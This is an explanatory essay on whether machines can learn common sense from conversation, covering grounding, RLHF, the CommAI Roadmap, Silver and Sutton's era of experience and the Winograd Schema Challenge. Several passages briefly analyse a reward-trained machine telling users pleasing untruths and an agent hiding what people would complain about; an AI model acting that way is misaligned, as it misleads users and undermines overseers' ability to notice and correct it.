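# Teaching machines common sense through conversation with people

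## What common sense is, and what it means to learn it from conversation

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement about things, people and situations that speakers assume and rarely state. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give it to machines since the 1950s, and they still disagree about where a machine could get it. Some think a large enough body of writing already contains it. Others think a machine has to see and handle things first. A third group, whose view is the main subject here, thinks people pass on common sense by talking with a learner, telling it things, answering its questions and correcting its mistakes.

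An ordinary instruction gives some idea of how much common sense people have to pass on to a machine. Someone leaving the kitchen might say, "Take the cake out when it's done." The listener needs to know some facts: she means out of the oven, and the tin will be hot enough to burn a bare hand. The listener also has to infer that the tin should go on something heatproof, because it would scorch a wooden table. Finally, the listener needs to know what this particular speaker wants. Most bakers take a clean skewer to mean that the middle has set, but how brown the top should be is up to her, and she may like it darker than most people do.

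The case for learning by conversation is stronger for some of these than for others. Facts about hot tins are the same for everyone, and plenty of cookery books print them. Anyone who has the facts can draw the inference. Her taste in crust isn't in any book, and the obvious way to learn it is to ask her.

An early definition of common sense covers mainly inference. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) described the Advice Taker, a program he had not yet built. A user would improve it by telling it about its surroundings and what she wanted from it, without rewriting the program. By McCarthy's definition, such a program had common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people told it and what it already knew. For example, an Advice Taker that knows that hot metal scorches wood, and is told that the tin is hot, should conclude that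 a wooden table is a bad place for it. Telling was therefore part of the idea from the start, but McCarthy had in mind sentences in a formal language, and a program can take advice without asking what the adviser meant.

Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, take a broader view. They show the scope of common sense with questions that sound silly, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Answering these questions takes basic knowledge of time, space, physical interactions and people. Davis and Marcus add that common-sense reasoning is nearly always plausible reasoning, meaning that its conclusions are reasonable given what one knows but might still be wrong. They also describe the knowledge behind it as "largely unverbalized",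 and they suspect that much of it sits in a long tail of facts that each come up very rarely. Their example is a robot waiter that picks up a glass with a dead cockroach in it. The robot should not pour the wine, but few texts are likely to mention that.

Their article also uses cake as an example. ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts that ordinary volunteers helped to assemble, contains one link placing cake in an oven and another recording that people eat cake. Both are true of cakes in general, but they can't both be true of one cake at the same moment. People know without being told to wait until the cake is out of the oven, but a program that holds only these two links has no information from which to infer this.

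The cockroach example can support either side of the later argument. If nobody writes such facts down, a system that learns from text may never encounter them. Yet Davis and Marcus note that an intelligent robot would probably infer the fact when needed rather than store it, so its absence from texts might not matter much. Their description of common-sense knowledge has held up better than their judgment that machines in 2015 largely lacked common-sense reasoning, which is now out of date. By 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière) listed answering common-sense questions among the things that language models do.

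### Two meanings of "grounding"

Much of the dispute arises because researchers use the word "grounding" to mean different things. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) explains that people who build language-processing systems usually mean linking words to some context, such as an image or a knowledge base, while cognitive scientists mean the process by which two speakers build up shared information. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses, but two of them are enough to discuss learning from conversation.

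Symbol grounding is the connection between a word and the things in the world it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990 with a thought experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. A learner who knows no language gets a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner can look up a string of characters but finds only more strings to look up, and never reaches the things the words stand for. Harnad directed this argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think a similar worry applies to language models, which work on lists of numbers instead.

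Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other. The classic account is Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991). In one of their recorded exchanges, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Clark and Brennan argue that the man had not succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she understood it. A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. One person presents some words, and the other accepts them by giving evidence of understanding. People look for positive signs, such as an "uh huh", a next remark that fits, or continued attention, because the absence of complaint is rarely enough.

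In this way, the two build up common ground, which is what both know and both take the other to know. Clark and Brennan propose that they need to understand each other only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This criterion depends on the purpose, so a telephone number has to be understood more exactly than gossip. The two can also have different standards. In Clark and Brennan's example, a father teaching a five-year-old boy a game keeps testing him long after the boy thinks he has understood. Someone teaching a machine through conversation will fairly often need to keep testing it in the same way.

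The cake example shows that a machine can have one kind of grounding without the other. A kitchen robot with a camera and a heat sensor can find the cake, the tin and the oven, and can tell pale from brown, so its words are connected to things about as well as an engineer could want. But if it never checks what "done" means to the woman who gave the order, it may take the cake out at light gold when she wanted it dark. An assistant that has only ever handled text could ask her over the telephone whether she goes by the skewer or by the colour. If she says the colour, nearly chocolate, and agrees when the assistant repeats this back, they have settled what "done" means well enough for current purposes, even if the assistant has no link to any actual cake.

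Researchers dispute whether it really has none. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on text alone can have words that refer to things, and that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked inside trained networks and traced how information about the surroundings contributes to word prediction. They concluded that symbol grounding can emerge without anyone training for it. They found the effect in two current network designs but not in an older one, the one-directional LSTM, so it seems to depend on how the network passes information along.

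Sources also disagree about what counts as common ground in the telephone call. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) says common ground requires shared perception of a shared world, as well as discussion and negotiation. By that standard, the assistant and the woman have less in common than they think. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) reports a less demanding usage, in which a person and a machine have common ground if they are aligned on the task, even if their minds and experience are not alike. This usage seems to fit the oven example better. The machine must still decide whether to act or ask, given how unsure it is about the user's goal and how much harm a wrong action could do. The same survey finds this decision in earlier work on agents.

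The two senses are still connected. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the same expression can relate to the world differently for different speakers, because they perceive and know different things. For example, two bakers may each have a definite idea of when a cake is "done" and still need to talk before they mean the same thing by the word.

### How a language model learns

Most of the systems in this debate are now large language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers, called weights, that take in text and produce text. Their training begins with next-word prediction, or pre-training. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model estimates how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The training procedure compares this estimate with the actual next token and adjusts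 the weights to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. A model trained on enough recipes will give "oven" a high probability after the words "take the cake out of the". Models such as GPT-3 go through this process on hundreds of billions of words.

OpenAI said it trained its GPT-3 model further because predicting the next word of a web page differs from doing what somebody asked. This further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them.

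Writing a good answer is slower and harder than choosing the better of two. Preference optimisation therefore uses such choices to train a model, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the process that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, people compare pairs of the model's answers after supervised fine-tuning. Engineers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people would rate an answer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, and training raises the probability of whatever scores well.

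*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people's numerical scores tend to be inconsistent, so it is safer to ask them to compare answers, and that a reward model trained on these comparisons can judge far more answers than anyone could pay people to read. Engineers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the pre-trained model. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes this penalty as a way to stop the model from forgetting what it had learnt. Some newer methods leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs.

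### Four sources of training

A fixed corpus is a body of recorded text that does not change in response to what the learner says or does. Pre-training uses one, and so does supervised fine-tuning once the people have written their answers. Interaction is the opposite extreme, an exchange in which the partner's next message depends on what the learner just said or did. The woman with the cake is interacting when she says "no, darker than that", because she is responding to a particular mistake.

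Paid annotators' ratings fall between the two, though they can seem more conversational than they are. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, hired labellers ranked several finished answers to each request that a customer had typed, so the people ranking the answers were not the people who had asked for them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the same arrangement as standard, with annotators receiving an input and two responses and rating which is better according to some criteria. No one replies to the model. If a customer asks when to take her cake out, the labeller can prefer an answer that suggests testing it with a skewer to one that gives a baking time. The model then learns something about what labellers think of baking advice, but it does not learn how the customer likes her crust or get any practice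 in asking.

Still, RLHF involves more than reading, because people compare answers that the model itself produced. Engineers often run the process in rounds, collecting new ratings on the improved model's answers before training it again, so what the annotators see depends on the model's earlier training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates offline RLHF, which uses only preferences collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which gathers more as it goes. Online RLHF is a slow and limited form of interaction, since each comparison provides one bit of feedback and the wait between rounds may be long.

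Logs of real conversations also record what a person wanted. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method that trains on users' own conversations, including their unprompted corrections. A log may contain a correction such as "no, darker than that", which a cookery book will not. But for the model being trained, the log is as fixed as a cookery book. The user was responding to the system she was using at the time, so if the new model makes a different mistake, she isn't there to correct it.

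Live learning during use closes that gap. The user corrects the system's answer, the correction changes the system, and she can then correct the changed version. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used fixed training data. Its authors hope later work will use a continually updating model and expect major gains from it, but their experiments did not test this. The missing test matters a good deal because the case for learning from conversation depends most on live learning.

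### Where the lesson stays

A system that has learnt that the woman likes a dark crust must store that fact somewhere, and the possible places differ in how long the fact lasts and which users it affects.

| Place | What changes | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Nothing in the model; her remark stays in the text that the model takes in before each reply | Until the conversation ends | Her |
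| A stored memory | A note outside the model, which the system can look up another day | Until somebody deletes it | Her |
| Weights for one user | A personal version of the model, or a small personal addition to it | Until later training overwrites it | Her |
| Weights shared by all users | The model itself | Until later training overwrites it | Everyone |

People who say that a chatbot "learns from its users" may mean any row of the table, and each row calls for different evidence. A model's ability to adapt within one conversation may come entirely from pre-training. A system that stores memories needs a way to choose what to store. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* mentions systems that pick out, from a long stream of events, the milestones that a user is likely to remember and refer back to. Her taste in crust belongs in a memory or in weights used only for her, because putting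 it in the shared weights would lead to other people's cakes being burnt. A general lesson about hot tins is most useful in the shared weights, but a false or malicious lesson would also do the most harm there.

### The three views

The conversational view is that a machine gains common sense from people who instruct, answer and correct it, and that a fixed corpus is no substitute. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues drew up a research roadmap along these lines in 2015. The textual view is that people have written down enough, directly or by implication, for a model to pick up common sense by predicting text. Its supporters point to scores on common-sense tests. The perceptual view is that a machine must connect words to seeing and acting before books or talk can teach it what they mean. These views can overlap. For example, *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* proposes that machines learn meanings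 from people who teach them, and that teacher and learner perceive the same world.

The two views disagree about whether writing contains the things people seldom bother to state, whether a reply to one's own mistake teaches more than a record of somebody else's, and whether either approach can work without perception. Learning from conversation also raises the safety questions of whether a system will learn to be right or only to please the people it talks to, and what it will learn from people who mean harm.

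## The view that machines must learn by talking with people

The most direct arguments for learning by conversation came from researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory in the mid-2010s. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) wrote that "communication is, by its very nature, interactive", and compared a good lecture, or studying with a group of peers, with reading a book alone. In conversation, a learner can ask for an explanation or for feedback on its work, and the other person can adapt what they say to what the learner has understood so far. The researchers therefore did not want to train their machine on "a static set of labeled examples", the usual practice.

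Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016), in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, granted that a program can learn general statistical associations from a lot of annotated data. But they called this "very far from interactive communication", in which speakers keep updating what they know. They thought some abilities only make sense in an exchange, such as referring to one particular thing so that a listener can pick it out, or asking a good question.

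None of these writers numbered the steps of the argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Communication is interactive, in that each speaker adjusts to what the other has just said or done.
2. A learner that can ask questions can get the information it lacks.
3. A recorded conversation contains no reply to the learner's own mistakes.
4. So a learner that has only recorded text is missing something that a partner could have given it.

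### Testing the argument

Conversation is interactive, and Clark and Brennan's recordings show how much of it consists of people checking that they understand each other. Writing is less interactive, since people can learn from a cookery book without ever meeting its author. Mikolov and colleagues mention cookery books when they remark that people have put a very large part of their knowledge into language, and that a machine that mastered language could get at most of it. The interactive nature of communication is a good reason to think a machine needs practice in conversation to become good at it, but a much weaker reason to think a machine needs conversation to learn a fact such as "hot tins burn".

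A machine can learn by asking questions only if it detects that something is missing, turns that into a question, and finds somebody who knows the answer and can put it into words. Common sense is hard to ask about because so much of it is knowledge that people have never put into words. But people who can't list what they know can still notice when something goes wrong. Hardly anyone would think to warn a robot waiter about cockroaches in wine glasses, but any customer would object to finding one. Correction may therefore draw out knowledge that questions would miss, which is probably the best argument for the conversational view where common sense is concerned. However, the robot has to make the mistake first. If Davis and Marcus are right that such facts belong to a long tail of rare cases, a robot that learned them one at a time would have to make an enormous number of mistakes.

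A recorded conversation can't respond to a mistake the learner makes later, but it may well contain a reply to someone else who made the same mistake, and a large corpus probably covers most of the common ones. The corpus is only certain to lack replies to mistakes nobody has made and information about the particular person the system is serving. Replies to the learner's own mistakes can also come from sources other than people. When a program writes code and runs it, the error message is a response to that program's mistake. This part of the argument therefore supports learning from interaction in general, not specifically from interaction with people.

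Text alone leaves a gap, but the argument doesn't establish how large it is or when the talking should happen. Lazaridou and colleagues said they did not want to abandon passive learning, and they expected large-scale statistics to remain important for producing grammatical sentences and recognising kinds of objects. Anyone who says that machines *must* learn by talking needs evidence that what text leaves out matters and that a model can't infer it from what text includes.

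### Earlier attempts

Mikolov and colleagues traced their plan to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that engineers build a "child machine" and teach it through rewards and language. Turing assumed that people would program most of the child by hand, and he estimated that this would take sixty programmers fifty years.

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from the early 1970s, was a program that held typed conversations about toy blocks on a simulated table and moved the blocks on request. Its surroundings, known as the Blocks World, were simple enough for Winograd to write in what the program needed to know about them, rather than have it learn this from the people it talked to. According to Mikolov and colleagues, the approach failed to spread because systems of that period could learn very little, so using one in the real world would have required coding all the necessary knowledge by hand, which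 proved infeasible.

### The Roadmap, step by step

Mikolov and colleagues wanted to keep the small simulated world but remove the hand-written knowledge. In their simulation, which they described as a "kindergarten", the machine being trained is called the Learner. The Teacher is a script that sets tasks, answers certain requests and gives reward. The Environment is another script, much like an old text-based adventure game, with a grid of squares, walls, water and a few objects such as a pear and a mug. The Learner explores it by sending commands and reading the replies. Messages from both scripts reach the Learner on one input channel as bits that spell out text, and a label at the start of each message identifies the sender.

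Mikolov and colleagues limited the reward to 1 or -1 so that human users would not later have to decide how much reward to give. The Learner tries to maximize its average reward over time, so it does better by solving tasks quickly. For each task, the Teacher stores a small set of expected responses and rewards the Learner only for an exact match. It can answer only a fixed list of requests.

The Learner first earns reward for repeating single characters, and then words. Next it learns to send commands to the Environment. At first it answers the Teacher's instruction with random characters addressed to no one. Eventually it finds a message that contains the right command, and later the shortest such message. Up to this point it can earn reward without connecting the command to anything. The Teacher then rewards it only when the command has its intended effect, so a correctly spelt order to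 move earns nothing if a wall is in the way.

The orders then become more general. When the Teacher tells the Learner to pick up "an object", the Environment doesn't recognise that word, so the Learner has to try the apple, the pear and others until one works. Later it learns to look first. The Teacher also starts to name whole sequences of actions. The Learner moves and looks, then moves and looks again and sees an apple, and the Teacher tells it that this is called "find an apple". Mikolov and colleagues point out that one example isn't enough, because the phrase might just mean carrying out those two commands twice. The Teacher has to repeat the lesson over different distances before the Learner can work out that it should keep going until it sees an apple.

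Searching at random for an apple can take a long time, so the Teacher also trains the Learner to ask. In Mikolov and colleagues' example, the Teacher sends "ask me how to find an apple". The Learner first sends the whole sentence to the Environment, which doesn't help. It then sends the Teacher only "how to find an apple", and the Teacher replies "turn right and move and move and pick the apple". The Learner sends these four commands separately to the Environment, which confirms each one, and the Learner receives a reward of 1.

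In later trials the Teacher only sets the task, and the Learner has to take the initiative. It has an incentive to ask for help because asking saves time. In the exchange above, a Learner that asked correctly straight away would earn 1 for five messages of its own, or 0.2 per message. If a random search took, say, forty messages, the Learner would earn 0.025 per message for the same apple, an eighth as much. A Learner that maximises average reward should therefore learn to ask. But a question takes only one of the Learner's messages and no effort from the scripted Teacher, so the Learner has a reason to ask whenever the Teacher might have an answer. Human users would tire of so many questions.

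These exchanges count as interaction, but they are not conversations with people. The Teacher can't do the checking that Clark and Brennan describe, because a program that recognises right answers by matching them against a list can't distinguish a misunderstanding from an unusual choice of words.

### The handover to people

The Learner was to meet human users only after this training. Mikolov and colleagues hoped the simulation would produce a machine that could generalise from a few examples and then learn what it needed from users and the Internet. They did not expect the simulation itself to teach it much about the world. They left open when the machine should start talking to people, but thought that letting it do so before it had mastered the basics would be "pointless, and possibly even strongly misleading".

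They imagine the finished machine as an assistant to Alice, an elderly woman who lives alone. Her son Bob tells it that her doctor advises her to move for at least an hour a day. Alice will agree to no more than 15 minutes of exercise, so the assistant finds her a 15-minute yoga video. A few hours later, she mentions that she is going out for groceries. The assistant looks up walking speeds and the distances to nearby shops, then suggests walking to a market that is about 45 minutes away round trip, which would bring her total to an hour.

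In this story neither Alice nor Bob tells the assistant that a walk to the shops counts as exercise. That inference is a good example of common sense, and no lesson in the kindergarten would have taught it. The machine would have to learn it from reading or from other users, and the Roadmap is vague about how. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) made a similar criticism when they compared plans for reaching human-level AI in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*. They knew of no proposal besides the Roadmap that described how to train such a machine from beginning to end, but they found nothing concrete in it for the harder tasks.

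Mikolov and colleagues conceded that a machine that learns about the world only through language might fail to develop skills that people gain by observing their surroundings. They saw what seemed to be a fundamental difference between the symbols of language and the continuous world that people perceive. They replied that language already conveys much of what people perceive, and that a separate system could turn camera images into labels for the machine to read. If this was not enough, they would send simple encodings of images down the same channel and add lessons on recognising shapes. They also worried that a simulation might lead them to overestimate the importance of things that seldom come up in real life.

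They were more confident about control. Because the machine was supposed to be useful, they wanted users to control its motivation directly, by giving reward over the same channel they talked on. They expected that users would later do this mostly with ordinary words. If a user said "No, don't do this again", the machine would associate the words with negative reward and change its behaviour. This makes correction easy, but a user who rewards good news also trains the machine to give her good news, whether or not it is true.

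Another part of the plan is hard to reconcile with user control. Mikolov and colleagues suggested that explicit reward might stop in the Learner's "adulthood", when curiosity would keep it learning for its own sake. Users could still give a reward if they needed to, but the Roadmap doesn't discuss what should happen if that reward conflicts with what the machine has come to pursue by itself. In 2015 the researchers thought it premature to discuss the "friendliness" of AI, because they expected such machines to need years, if not decades, to compete with people.

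### What became of CommAI

Facebook released software for building these lessons in 2016. InfoQ's *CommAI, a Training and Testing AI System by Facebook* (2016) described a platform, CommAI-env, that gave a learner tasks and rewarded it for each correct answer. That year Jason Weston, also at Facebook, made a related case for dialogue-based learning, in which the partner's replies serve as the training signal.

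*CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) then proposed a much simpler set of tasks, called CommAI-mini. The environment describes a pattern of letters in simplified English and asks whether a given string fits it. For example, the description might be "HL and RM and BT" and the string RMBTBTHLHLBT. The answer is "true", because the string consists only of those three pairs of letters and uses each at least once. If the learner gets it wrong, the environment says so and gives the right answer. The learner receives and sends one bit at a time, so it must also discover which groups of bits make up a letter.

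These tasks teach through instructions and spoken-style correction, as a conversation might, but leave out almost everything that people talk about. Baroni and colleagues chose letter patterns because they are simple and well understood, and noted that the same kind of instruction could go with simple physics tasks. A machine that solved CommAI-mini would have shown that it could learn from verbal correction, but not that it had any everyday knowledge. Baroni and colleagues conjectured that the machine learning of the time could not solve even these tasks without astronomical numbers of training examples.

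A public competition soon tested something close to this. The Roadmap had proposed such a competition, and the research company GoodAI launched its General AI Challenge in February 2017. GoodAI's *Round results* explains that entrants had to train an agent to hold a dialogue with the platform and to use the skills it already had to learn new ones more easily. The challenge ran on a modified copy of Facebook's software that exchanged whole bytes instead of single bits, which presumably made the earliest steps easier. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports 13 submissions, including eight agents, none of which could solve the curriculum. Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, announced that there was no winner and the top four efforts would receive $7,000 in prizes.

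Eight failed agents are weak evidence against learning by conversation. Mikolov and colleagues had designed their environment to expose what existing methods couldn't do, and it did. They had also hoped it would lead someone to invent a method that could do those things, but the competition didn't produce one. Facebook's project gradually stopped. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the CommAI-env code as archived and last changed in September 2020.

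### Why large corpora overtook it

Lazaridou and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that a human teacher has to be present at every step of the training, which limits how much training there can be. Baroni was an author of both this criticism and the Roadmap. A scripted Teacher avoids the problem, but somebody has to write the script, so the hand-work that SHRDLU's programmer put into the learner now goes into the Teacher. Web text needs no teacher, because people have already written it for other reasons.

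In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give a broader explanation of why researchers turned to corpora of human writing. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from reward. They recall that such programs matched or beat people at Go, chess, poker and many video games, where a simulator provides a clear score, but did not progress to open-ended problems, where the reward is much harder to define. Corpora contain examples of a huge variety of tasks, and models trained on them became competent at a wide range of things, so researchers largely dropped learning from experience. Silver and Sutton favor learning from experience and think something valuable was lost, so their explanation is a concession and deserves some weight. It seems to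 fit CommAI as well, since the kindergarten was also a simulator with a clear score.

Mikolov and colleagues also planned to teach the machine to communicate first and to read afterwards, which turned out to be the less productive order. The developers of today's language models trained them on enormous amounts of text first and added human feedback later. The Roadmap considers a model of fixed size with "immensely large capacity", but Mikolov and colleagues preferred one that grows new units as it learns, because they doubted that the fixed kind would develop a useful internal structure. Large language models are much closer to the fixed-size design.

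Today's models can almost certainly follow instructions like those in CommAI-mini, but only after training on far more text than any person could read. The 2017 conjecture may therefore still be correct as originally worded.

Learning from text first may also have made it easier for machines to learn from conversation, because a system that already understands "no, darker than that" doesn't have to be taught what a correction is. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, researchers fell back on static data because it was hard to extract a usable training signal from ordinary talk, and capable language models have now made this easier.

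### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton make the best-known recent case for learning through interaction, though not specifically interaction with people. They argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that a system trained to imitate people can't discover what people don't yet know. They say a system needs data that improves as it does, which it can get by acting and observing the results. Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

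This argument isn't really about common sense. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but object that it goes no further. Ordinary people have common sense, so a machine limited to human-level ability could still acquire it. They also argue that a system trained on the thinking of a thousand years ago would have inherited the errors of that time, and that only contact with the real world could have corrected them. That is true, but a machine that had questioned people a thousand years ago would have inherited the same errors, so the example favours experiment over conversation as much as over reading.

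Their account of reward is more relevant to conversation. Silver and Sutton distinguish a judgement made in advance from a "grounded" reward, which measures what happened. This sense of "grounded" concerns the source of a reward, not the meaning of a word. An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it judges in advance. A user who bakes the cake, eats it and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. Her report is a person's opinion, but it is grounded because it describes a consequence of the advice. By this definition, the woman's complaint about her pale crust is also grounded, unlike most of the ratings that annotators give in ordinary RLHF.

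They also suggest combining what users say with other measurements. If a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness, for example, a neural network could turn her heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. The assistant would learn from that reward continually, while her occasional reports of how satisfied she is would adjust how the network combines the measurements. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning that no person supervises directly.

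Silver and Sutton expect this kind of learning to increase some risks. Agents that act on their own over long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in, and systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton also mention job losses.

Silver and Sutton also see three safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adjust when its surroundings change, for example when hardware breaks down, and it could recognise that its behaviour is causing people concern or distress and change it. Second, people could correct a badly chosen reward bit by bit. Silver and Sutton suggest that, in the well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change the machine's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Third, real-world trials take time, which may slow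 AI's self-improvement.

These benefits depend on conditions that may not hold. Signs of concern help only if people notice the problem in time, and an agent that learns to avoid complaints might do so by hiding what people would complain about. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. Real-world trials delay only the learning that needs the physical world. Other experience can accumulate quickly, as AlphaProof's hundred million proofs show.

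People have a rather small part in this plan. Silver and Sutton want agents to get beyond "interacting via human dialogue alone", although they add in a footnote that human interaction can be part of experience, as it is for a dog. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* gives users a much larger part and calls interaction with them "a core pillar of the era of experience". Weston and his co-authors argue that AI systems exist to help people and should therefore learn from the people they help. They name three advantages of data from these interactions: it arises during a real task and responds to what the model has just said, it changes as people's needs change, and it includes corrections and signs of frustration as well as scores. They hope that systems will absorb social norms and knowledge this way, which comes close to common sense. Their experiments, however, measured personalisation,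 instruction-following and reasoning.

In recent statements, Silver leans towards learning by trial and error. Physics World reports a talk in which he contrasted a student cramming for an exam with a baby exploring its world, and showed a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down. This example of learning by handling things fits the perceptual view better than the conversational one. Vollenweider (2026) writes in *Learning from experience* that Silver has left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round reported at around a billion dollars.

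Critics in 2026 have mostly questioned what the plan leaves out. Deniz (2026) agrees that machines should learn from a continuing stream of experience but, as the title *Experience Is More Than Reward* indicates, does not reduce experience to reward. The cake example gives one reason to agree, since a reward of -1 shows only that something was wrong, while the comment "too pale on top" also shows what to change.

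*The Shape of the Ask*, an essay by the blogger rustj, recounts a WIRED interview of 27 April 2026 in which Silver again predicted that the next major advance would come from action, trial and error, and simulated experience. The essay's subtitle calls "other minds" a small difficulty for this programme, but for common sense it could be a large one. A simulator can return the correct result of any move in Go because the rules define the game completely, whereas a simulated customer can only reflect what its designers already know, or its training data already contains, about customers. An assistant that practised on one would still have to ask the woman how dark she wants her crust.

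## The view that recorded text is enough

Web text was cheaper than a human teacher, and supporters of the textual view think it can also teach a model even the parts of common sense that nobody states outright. Web text also contains a great deal of conversation. On a baking forum, someone complains that her sponge sank, a stranger asks whether she opened the oven door early, and she admits that she did. A model trained on this thread gets an example of a mistake, a question about it and a diagnosis, although the model did not make the mistake itself.

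### How text can contain what nobody wrote

Even if no cookery book had ever warned that a tin from the oven burns a bare hand, the fact would still leave traces in text. Recipes tell the reader to put on oven gloves before taking the tin out, but not before pouring batter into it. Shops advertise mats that protect worktops from hot dishes. In a novel, a distracted father grabs a roasting tin and then holds his hand under the cold tap. A reader who knows that the tin is hot and that hot metal burns can predict all of these passages more easily.

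Next-word prediction rewards a model for using common-sense knowledge. The usual training penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a story has a man lift a tin out of the oven with his bare hands and the next word is "yelped", a model that gave "yelped" a probability of 1% receives a penalty of about 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for a model that gave it 50%.

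A model could get some of this improvement by learning that "oven" and "bare hands" tend to come before cries of pain. But that shortcut makes predictions worse in stories where the tin has stood on the counter overnight or somebody forgot to switch the oven on. Over enough variations, tracking how hot the tin is works better than any list of phrases. So a model that predicts text very well should end up representing the situations the text describes.

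Training doesn't guarantee this. If stories about cold ovens are rare, a model loses little by relying on the shortcut. What people choose to write is also a skewed sample of what is true. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, mention four-legged dogs as a case where word frequency may not match how common things are. Most dogs have four legs, so writers have little reason to mention the number unless a leg is missing.

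### The Winograd Schema Challenge

For most of the 2010s, the best-known test of whether programs had this kind of knowledge was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In the most famous pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, or because "it" is too small. "It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, and people seem to work this out from what they know about putting things into containers.

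The examiners pick one sentence of each pair at random and ask what "it" refers to. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it averages 50%. Levesque's rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve by noticing which words go together. For example, a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast doesn't qualify, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear in the same texts.

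*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts how machines beat the test. People get about 95% right. At the only competition, in 2016, six programs tried 60 related pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. In May 2019, a team led by Kocijan reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. The successful systems were language models trained on large collections of text and then on more pronoun problems with the answers supplied.

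Kocijan and colleagues include Levesque's collaborators Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had expected that no program could pass the test without common-sense knowledge. They now think they were wrong about the test, because they had assumed that machines would have to resolve these pronouns as people do, by using common sense. They also point out that the schemas cover a narrow range of topics. Only one concerns what people believe about other people's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts such as knitting. A model trained on pronoun problems might also be able to use what it has learnt about containers to resolve pronouns but not to pack a suitcase.

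Others had raised the objection early, which matters because critics who design a test and disown it once machines pass invite some suspicion. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of problem. Some of the flaws are also easy to check, and other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke the rule about word associations. Those sentences can't explain the whole result, because a system that scored 90.1% overall and got all 37 right would still have scored about 89% on the rest. A later study also corrected for lax scoring and for answers that had leaked into the training text, and the scores of existing models dropped significantly. That study covered models trained specifically on pronoun problems, so it is weaker evidence about the general-purpose models that came afterwards.

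Newer tests share many of these weaknesses. Kocijan and colleagues counted 104 text-based tests in BIG-bench and Davis's collection of common-sense benchmarks, which then held 157. Only one of the 104 accepted answers in the model's own words. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists reliance on multiple choice, leaked answers and inconsistent human baselines among the common problems of reasoning benchmarks. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) adds that many question sets have no theory of common sense behind them, so a high score doesn't show which parts of common sense a model has. Kocijan and colleagues suggest giving a system a new task in ordinary words or having someone question it interactively, which would test common sense partly through conversation, however the system acquired it.

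### Everyday reasoning in 2025 and 2026

SimpleBench tests models on questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions, that people without special training could answer better than the models available when it was made. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers each question five times. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the SimpleBench rankings with 76.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable later reached 81.9%.

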